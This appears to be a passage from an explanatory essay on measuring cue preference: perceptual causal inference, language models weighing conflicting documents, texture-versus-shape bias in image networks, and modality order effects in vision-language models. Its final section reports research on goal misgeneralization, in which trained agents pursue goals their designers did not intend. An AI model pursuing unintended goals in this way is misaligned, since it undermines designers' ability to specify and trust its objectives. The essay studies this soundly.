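2. The observer calculates how probable these positions would be if the light and the sound had one source, so that only noise separated them, and how probable they would be if there were two sources in different places.
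3. Combining this with a prior expectation about how often lights and sounds share a source gives the probability of one source.
4. The observer estimates the sound's position under each assumption. With one source, the estimate is a reliability-weighted average of both cues. With two, it ignores the light.
5. The final estimate averages these two positions:

position of sound = P(one source) × combined estimate + P(two sources) × estimate from sound alone.

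In what researchers call *causal inference*, the observer combines the cues only to the extent that a single source is probable, without having to decide whether there is one.

In the experiment, 19 people saw a flash and heard a burst of noise, each lasting 35 milliseconds and coming from any of five positions 5 degrees apart, and reported the position of both. The flash had less influence on where people heard the sound as the gap between the two widened. The causal-inference model, with four fitted parameters, explained 97% of the variation in 250 response frequencies, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the cues. Scarfe's warning about R² applies here too, but the data were also far more probable under causal inference than under that model or one that never combines the cues.

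The fitted noise was 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing. The prior probability of one source was only 28%, and the model expected sources to be spread around the centre with a standard deviation of 12.3 degrees. The table applies these values to a simplified version of the model, which considers only the gap between the two positions and ignores people's tendency to answer near the centre. In the last column, the light is blurred until it is as hard to locate as the sound:

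| Perceived gap | Probability of one source (sharp light) | Sound shifts towards sharp light by | Sound shifts towards blurred light by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 42% | 2.0° | 1.0° |
| 10° | 35% | 3.3° | 1.7° |
| 20° | 13% | 2.4° | 2.3° |
| 30° | 2% | 0.5° | 1.6° |

The sharp light has less effect at 20 degrees than at 10, even in absolute terms. At 30 degrees, which is beyond the range of the experiment, the blurred light has more effect than the sharp one, because its position is vague enough that the two cues could still have a common source, whereas the sharp light is clearly in a different place from the other cue. Making a cue stronger can therefore reduce its influence when the cues are far apart.

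Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people said on each trial whether they perceived one source or two. People reported one source less often as the gap between the light and the sound grew, as the model predicts. When they reported two, they tended to place the sound slightly further from the light than it really was. This can happen without the light repelling the sound, because noise makes the sound seem further from the light on some trials, and people are most likely to report two sources on those trials. Sorting trials by that report therefore selects errors away from the light. An experimenter who sorts a language model's answers by whether the model called a document unreliable could create a similar artefact.

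People also differ in their prior expectation that the cues have a common source. According to the review *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration*, people with a stronger expectation combine the cues more, and a person's expectation is stable over time within a task. Two people with equally good sight and hearing could therefore respond differently to the same discrepancy.

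### Wrong values in documents

Language models face a similar problem when a document contradicts what they learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places (the paper's counts by subject add up to 1,278). They asked each question first without a document, to get the model's own answer, and then with a document in which they had changed the correct answer. For doses, news and sports records, they multiplied the correct value by ten factors from 0.1 to 10. For names, they made slight, significant or comical changes, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene (slight) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

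When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Adoption fell as the document's value moved further from the model's own. It also fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for each ten-point rise in the probability the model had given its own answer.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, and the correct value in the source was 30 mg. With the document, it answered as follows:

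| Dose in document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model adopted a moderately excessive dose and rejected an absurd one, although both were equally legible. But distance alone can't explain every result in the table, because the model also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own 20 mg than 45 mg is, in both difference and ratio. The lower figure may have been less plausible to the model because a 20 mg dose would exceed a maximum of 12 mg but not one of 45 mg.

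Another example is poor evidence on whether models ignore discrepancy, because the answer listed as correct is impossible. It gives the Olympic record for the 10,000 metres in speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. GPT-4o adopted a time ten times as long, about eight minutes, which is more realistic.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, used part of the same benchmark to test how a model's knowledge changes the effect of discrepancy. They asked each question 32 times without a document. They classed a fact as highly known if at least 85% of the answers were right, and as unknown if none were. They then shifted the dates in the documents by 20 to 200 years. As the shift grew, agreement with the document fell rapidly for highly known facts but stayed above 70% for unknown and weakly known facts, even at the largest shifts.

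Causal inference offers a partial explanation, because in that account the effect of a discrepancy depends on its size relative to the observer's uncertainty. If a model is very uncertain about when an event happened, an error of 100 years may not be surprising. But some errors should be obvious even without the correct fact. In one example, the researchers changed the year of a village census from 2006 to 2106, and a model can rule out a past census in 2106 without any information about the village.

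*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the change to the answer, the length of the supporting text and the popularity of the subject as separate factors. The experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory, and made it choose between that answer and the document's. A minor change replaced the correct answer with another of the same kind, while a major change replaced it with something from a different category. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B followed the document on 65% of minor changes and 20% of major ones, and Qwen2.5-72B did so on 70% and 24%.

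A major change may fail for a reason unrelated to the model's memory. If a question asks for someone's birthplace and the document's answer is a fruit, the model can reject that answer from the question alone. Unexpectedly, Llama followed a single sentence 55% of the time, but a paragraph with supporting evidence and reasoning only 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues report the average for each factor separately, so their results don't show whether text length mattered more for minor or for major changes.

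The models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not describe current models.

### Varying strength and discrepancy separately

A model can adopt 45 mg from one leaflet and reject 300 mg from another without giving the second leaflet less weight. Suppose that, with the question alone, a model's log-odds are −2 for 45 mg over 20 mg and −8 for 300 mg over 20 mg. If each leaflet adds 5 in favour of its own figure, the joint log-odds are +3 for 45 mg and −3 for 300 mg, so the model adopts only the first figure. If the second leaflet had instead moved the log-odds from −8 to just −7, the larger discrepancy would have reduced its influence.

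ClashEval recorded how often models adopted each value, and those frequencies can't distinguish these two cases. An experimenter could distinguish them by measuring the log-odds of the same two answers with and without the document, then comparing the size of the shift across discrepancies. This problem doesn't affect Knill's slant experiment in the same way, because under ordinary averaging a cue's weight stays constant as the conflict grows.

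The experimenter can separate strength from discrepancy by varying both in a grid. For the olanzapine question, the nine leaflets could print 24, 45 or 300 mg at each of three levels of smudging. Two separate series, one varying the smudging and the other the figure, could miss that the effect of smudging depends on the figure, just as two one-sided series can miss an interaction between strengths. Causal inference predicts this kind of dependence, since a sharp light has more influence than a blurred one at small gaps and less at large ones.

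The experimenter should measure discrepancy from the observer's own answer, because that is the answer that conflicts with the document. In the olanzapine example, the document's correct value of 30 mg had no discrepancy by the benchmark's multipliers, but it was 10 mg away from GPT-4o's answer. The same document would have different discrepancies for two models that gave different answers from memory.

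The experimenter also needs to check that the model reads each leaflet correctly, and can do this by asking it to copy the printed dose without asking whether the dose is right. If the model copies 300 mg but answers 20 mg to the medical question, it read the figure but did not adopt it. If it copies 30 mg, the smudging has removed a zero and reduced the discrepancy that the experimenter meant to hold constant.

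## Whether a preference remains once strength is accounted for

An observer has a *preference* if it still leans towards one cue when both are equally strong. Experimenters measure this by setting two cues of matched strength against each other. Preference is easy to confuse with *sensitivity* and *reliance*. Sensitivity is how well an observer can use a cue at all, which experimenters measure by showing that cue alone. Reliance is how much an observer's performance on ordinary images falls when experimenters remove or weaken a cue.

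### How the three come apart

A hypothetical network classifies images as either "cat" or "elephant". A cat's outline alone produces log-odds of +4 for "cat", and so does cat fur alone. Elephant skin alone produces −4. When shape and texture appear together, the network gives full weight to the texture evidence but only three-quarters weight to the shape evidence.

| Image | Log-odds of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
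|---|---|---|
| Cat outline with cat fur | 3 + 4 = +7 | 99.9% |
| Cat outline, texture removed | +4 | 98.2% |
| Cat fur, outline removed | +4 | 98.2% |
| Cat outline with elephant skin | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |

This network follows texture in 73% of conflicts when the cues are equally strong, but removing the texture from an ordinary cat image lowers its performance by less than two percentage points. It has a preference for texture but barely relies on it, because the outline alone is enough to identify the cat.

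The same network shows that preference can differ from sensitivity, since it recognises a cat equally well from either cue but favours texture when the two conflict. Its sensitivity also differs from its reliance, since it can recognise the cat from fur alone but hardly needs the fur. A task can also require a cue that is uninformative on its own. If the right answer is "yes" only when two lamps are both on or both off, one lamp alone gives no information, so covering either lamp reduces performance to guessing.

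Reliance on a cue depends on the images as well as the observer. If the outline were so faint that it gave only +1, removing the fur would cut the probability of "cat" from 99% to 73%. From clear photographs alone, an experimenter would conclude that the network barely relies on texture, and from murky ones alone, that it relies on texture heavily.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues base their study on the difference between preference and reliance. They argue that a model may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is prominent, while depending on a different cue in natural images. Besides the background texture in the original conflict images, they object that the painted textures carry colour and pieces of local shape, such as parts of a chair, and that the icons people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape answers.

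Their alternative is to suppress one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy survives. They chose two treatments for each cue:

- For shape, they cut the photograph into a grid and either shuffled the patches or rotated each patch in place.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter or a Gaussian blur.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale or shuffled its colour channels.

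To check the shape and texture treatments, the researchers scored how much of each cue survived. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape, which they judged the best compromise among five smoothing methods. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 0.18 of the shape, and rotating the patches left 0.29. Both treatments had a texture score of 1.00. These texture scores don't reflect the fine detail that the borders between misplaced patches add to the picture, because the formula cannot go above 1.

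For the main experiment, they collected 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph briefly in one of five versions and chose from written category names or a "not clear" button. The models saw the same photographs, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows how much of their usual accuracy people and three of the models kept:

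| | Coarse shuffle (3 × 3) | Fine shuffle (6 × 6) | Texture filtered | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The researchers treat the coarse shuffle as a test of global shape and the fine shuffle as a test of local shape. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without most of the fine texture but only 28% without intact local shape. This is their main evidence against an inherent texture bias.

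The comparison between 80% and 28% has the same weakness as a conflict at a single mix, because the two treatments are not equally severe. By the researchers' scores, the filter removed about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle removed more than four fifths of the shape. With the coarse shuffle, ResNet-50 kept 83%, about the same as with the filter. So whether it seems to rely more on shape than on texture depends partly on the grid size.

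Some of the accuracy loss from shuffling is also due to the grid itself. As a control, the researchers drew the borders of the shuffled patches over the intact photograph. With a 4 × 4 grid, ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the drawn borders and 55% with real shuffling. With an 8 × 8 grid, it kept 54% with the borders and 7% with shuffling. As the researchers point out, shuffling is clearly worse than borders alone. But the borders also interrupt some of the object's contours, so this control can't fully separate the artefact from the loss of shape.

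The choice of photographs also matters. The researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and these probably contain more than enough evidence from every cue. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after texture filtering and 24% after fine shuffling, although this task is also harder because the classes are much narrower. Fine shuffling still did more harm than filtering in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls, which the network could identify with unusually little local shape.

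Kim and colleagues object that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture, still depends on relative measures, and doesn't show the increase in shape preference they expect from shape-focused training. In the last objection, they treat it as a measure of preference, but the method measures reliance.

Burgert and colleagues' results show that ResNet-50 can recognise most clear photographs without their fine texture, but a network that can do this may still follow texture when cues conflict, as the invented network illustrates. The paper's title says these networks "are not biased towards texture", which is a broader claim than the experiment supports unless "biased" means "reliant".

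### The argument from equal strength

If neither suppression nor a conflict at a single mix can establish a preference, an experimenter might try to remove differences in strength and see what is left:

1. Adjust the two cues until they are equally strong.
2. Put them in conflict.
3. If the observer still follows one cue more often, strength cannot explain the difference.
4. The remaining lean therefore belongs to the observer.

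The result depends on how the experimenter carries out step 1. The most natural choice is to match the cues by the model's own single-cue scores, but this can remove the difference that the experimenter wanted to study. Suppose a network learned a great deal about fur and skin from its training photographs but little about outlines. Outlines alone will then give it weak evidence. To equalise the cues, the experimenter has to sharpen the outlines or fade the textures until the network scores equally well on each alone, and it may then follow both equally often when they conflict. The experimenter would report no preference, even though the photographs taught the network to use textures far better than shapes.

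Matching the cues by how well people recognise them preserves this difference, but makes the result a comparison with people. A network that leans towards texture on these images gets more information from texture, relative to shape, than people do, or gives it more weight. This is a reasonable test of whether a network sees as people do. But matching the cues for young children or radiologists would change the size of the lean, and possibly its direction, even though the network stayed the same.

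Even if everyone agreed to use the model's own scores, different scores can give different answers. Take a cat's outline filled with bear fur, and a model that chooses among three animals:

| Cue shown alone | Cat | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a cat | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Bear fur | 19% | 1% | 80% |

Each cue gives its own answer a probability of 80%, and the entropy is 0.54 in both rows, so the cues are equally strong by either measure. But the outline almost rules out "bear", while the fur leaves "cat" a fair chance. The log-odds of "cat" over "bear" are +4.4 from the outline and −1.4 from the fur. If the model adds this evidence with equal weights and no prior leaning, the total is about +2.9, which gives "cat" a 95% probability over "bear". An experimenter who matched the cues by entropy would report a strong shape preference in a model that has none on the log-odds scale.

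Step 3 can fail even when the strengths are truly equal, because other factors also affect the choice. For example, the model may be biased toward answering "cat", or one answer may be more plausible than the other. The way the experimenter selects matched images can also leave the strengths unequal. Suppose that textures usually give a model more evidence than shapes, and that the single-cue scores contain some error. If the experimenter searches a large set for images with equal scores, the selected images will tend to be ones where error made the texture look weaker than it is. The model may then follow texture more often only because texture is still slightly stronger.

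Step 4 assumes that we know the observer's starting point. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim gave vision-language models a passage that contradicted their stored knowledge, either as text or as a picture of the same text. On a scale from −100 (only text) to +100 (only pictures), Qwen2.5-VL scored +10, following the passage somewhat more often as a picture, while LLaVA-v1.6 scored −35, following it much more often as text. When the researchers resized Qwen's pictures the way LLaVA's normally are, without changing the model itself, Qwen's score fell to −37.

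The experiment can't settle whether resizing is part of the observer or part of the stimulus. If it is part of the observer, the experiment changed the observer's preference; otherwise, the experiment weakened the picture, perhaps by making the print harder to read. But resizing doesn't fully explain the difference between the models, since applying Qwen's resizing to LLaVA moved LLaVA's score only from −35 to −31.

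### Three views of what a preference is

People who accept all these difficulties can still disagree about what to conclude.

One view is that a model's preference is its lean when the evidence for each cue is equal, provided that we measure evidence in log-odds between the two competing answers. Bayes' theorem justifies this scale, because it implies that independent evidence adds in log-odds. In the bear-fur example, this definition correctly identifies a model that treats both cues alike. A preference in this sense also predicts choices at untested strengths, as Barua and colleagues' fitted cue weights did. The drawback is that differences in sensitivity no longer count as preference, so a network that learned nothing about shape might have no preference against it. Someone who holds this view can reply that such a network fails to recognize shape, and that calling this a preference would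 hide the cause.

A second view is that it only matters which cue the model follows at the strengths that occur in use. A deployed model may never encounter cues of equal strength. The insurer with the scanned invoices and typed summaries, for example, can count how often the model follows each one on its own documents, without choosing a scale for strength. This view is less convincing when someone can choose the mix of strengths, for instance by wording a misleading caption as plainly as possible. The insurer then needs to know how the model responds to strengths that its past documents don't contain.

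The third view is that there is no stable preference. On this view, an apparent preference that changes with the dataset, wording and layout of the input only describes the results of one test, and equalising strength controls just one of many conditions that could reverse it. Lee, Yoon and Kim defend this position for text and images, concluding that modality preference is better understood as an artefact of the test than as a fixed property of the model.

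The first two views address different questions, and both can be right about the same model. The third is an empirical claim that further tests can support or undermine.

### When the order of the sources decides

Lee, Yoon and Kim tested 13 models. To establish a model's own answer to a question, they asked the question five times without any document and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then gave the model two passages supporting different wrong answers, one as text and the other as a picture of text. Each passage appeared in both forms, so a more persuasive passage could not favour either form overall. They also reversed the order of the text and the picture.

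The questions came from two datasets. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote separate passages for the competing answers. In NQ-SWAP, the passages are nearly identical real texts with different names or other answers substituted. Reversing the order changed the favoured form in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in 6 on NQ-SWAP. (The paper's tables give conflicting signs for one further model on each dataset, so each count could be one higher.)

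In 12 of the 14 reversals, the model favoured whichever source came last. One of the two exceptions was a model with almost no lean in either order. This suggests that many of the models tend fairly consistently to follow the last source, which can hide or exaggerate a lean towards text or pictures.

If the two tendencies add in log-odds, we can separate them:

log-odds of following the picture = lean + last-place advantage, when the picture comes last

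log-odds of following the picture = lean − last-place advantage, when the picture comes first.

The lean is then the average of the two values, and the last-place advantage is half their difference. The last-place advantage is comparable to the herring gulls' side preference. Applied to the results for four of the models, the calculation gives:

| Model | Follows picture when it comes first (ConflictQA) | Follows picture when it comes last (ConflictQA) | Last-place advantage (ConflictQA) | Lean to picture (ConflictQA) | Lean to picture (NQ-SWAP) |
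|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% | 0.2 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 31% | 90% | 1.5 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% | 2.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 9% | 7% | −0.1 | −2.4 | −0.8 |

The percentages are win shares, and for Claude they cover fewer than half of the ConflictQA questions.

An order effect alone is weak evidence against a stable preference. A constant lean towards text and a constant advantage for the last source would together produce exactly the 3% and 79% that make InternVL3-8B look so inconsistent. With only two orders, two such constants always fit, so the fit can't test whether the tendencies add. Measuring a response curve in each order could test this. If order only adds a constant, the two curves will be parallel in log-odds. If their slopes differ, order changes how much the evidence counts, and an average over the two orders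 would describe neither.

The differences between datasets are harder to explain away. Qwen3-Omni leaned towards pictures on ConflictQA and towards text on NQ-SWAP, even after averaging over order. Wording can also change the result. With the picture first, telling GPT-5.4 to consider both sources raised its score from 2 to 71 on the scale from −100 to +100, although the instruction was meant to make the model more balanced.

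On the other hand, Claude leaned towards pictures and the two LLaVA models towards text in both orders on both datasets. These consistent leans don't establish a preference at equal strength, though. On ConflictQA, Claude followed a single contradicting passage about 53% of the time when it was a picture and 21% when it was text, so the picture was the stronger cue for it. Qwen3-Omni followed a single passage almost equally often in either form, at around 86%, but rates this high can hide a difference in cue strength. The study didn't vary the legibility of the text or pictures, so it can't show whether Claude's lean would disappear at equal strength.

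For some of these models, then, the choice between text and pictures also depends on order and dataset, so a preference for one or the other doesn't fully describe it. The results don't rule out a stable rule that includes order as a variable.

### Colour and shape as an agent's goal

Researchers have made similar claims about the goals of trained agents. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue a goal their designers did not intend. They called this *goal misgeneralization*.

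In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials. The researchers described this as generalising by colour rather than shape.

This cue conflict tests a single mix of cues, with one shade of yellow, one shade of red and two shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two objects were not equally visible. The software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half of the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, simplified the mazes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

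The first 100 agents differed only in the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. This result suggests that most agents prefer colour to shape. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, so whether they seem to prefer colour or shape depends on the colour of the line.

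How the agents receive colour explains their choices. A digital picture consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has full red and full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses only the red channel, a green line is hard to see but a yellow gem is bright, so it goes to the gem. If it uses only the green channel, the green line and the gem are equally bright, so shape can determine which one it goes to.

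To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so much of the apparent choice between colour and shape came from an arbitrary choice of channel during training. But the channel can't explain the behaviour of one agent, which preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. This suggests that it had learned something about shape.

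*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used distance as a graded variable, rather than colour or shape. During training, the agent had always found cheese near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the researchers recorded whether the agent went to the cheese or missed it, often by heading for the corner. Three distances, including the one from the agent's decision point to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. The researchers conclude that the agent pursues several goals depending on the context.

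The prediction came from a logistic regression, which models log-odds as a weighted sum of variables. The behavioural data can't distinguish an agent that switches between goals from one with a single fixed rule, under which nearby cheese attracts it more strongly than distant cheese. The researchers also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. Changing one number in one of these channels often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. This is direct evidence, which a response curve can't provide, that the network represents a target location and acts on it.

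A response curve for colour and shape would need several steps of each. An experimenter could fade a yellow gem towards green by lowering its red value, gradually change its outline into a line, and combine the steps in a grid. Trials with only one object would show whether the agent can find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference. With objects placed as in their mazes, the curve would run from about 20% to about 80%, rather than from 0% to 100%, even for an agent with a perfectly consistent goal.

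Such a curve would allow the experimenter to say which object the agent will approach at a given colour and shape, and where its choice changes. It could also rule out some accounts of the goal. Langosco and colleagues describe the inference with Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

"Reach yellow things" and "reach things that are bright in the red channel" predict the same paths during training, when the only object to find is a yellow line. Trials that offer a choice between a red line and a green one can distinguish them, because the predicted paths then differ.

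The curve would not show that the agent values colour in itself, since the agent may approach yellow things only because it can't detect anything else. An untested goal might fit the data equally well. The curve would also describe only one trained agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and just one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. To attribute a preference to a training method, an experimenter would need response curves from many agents trained the same way.
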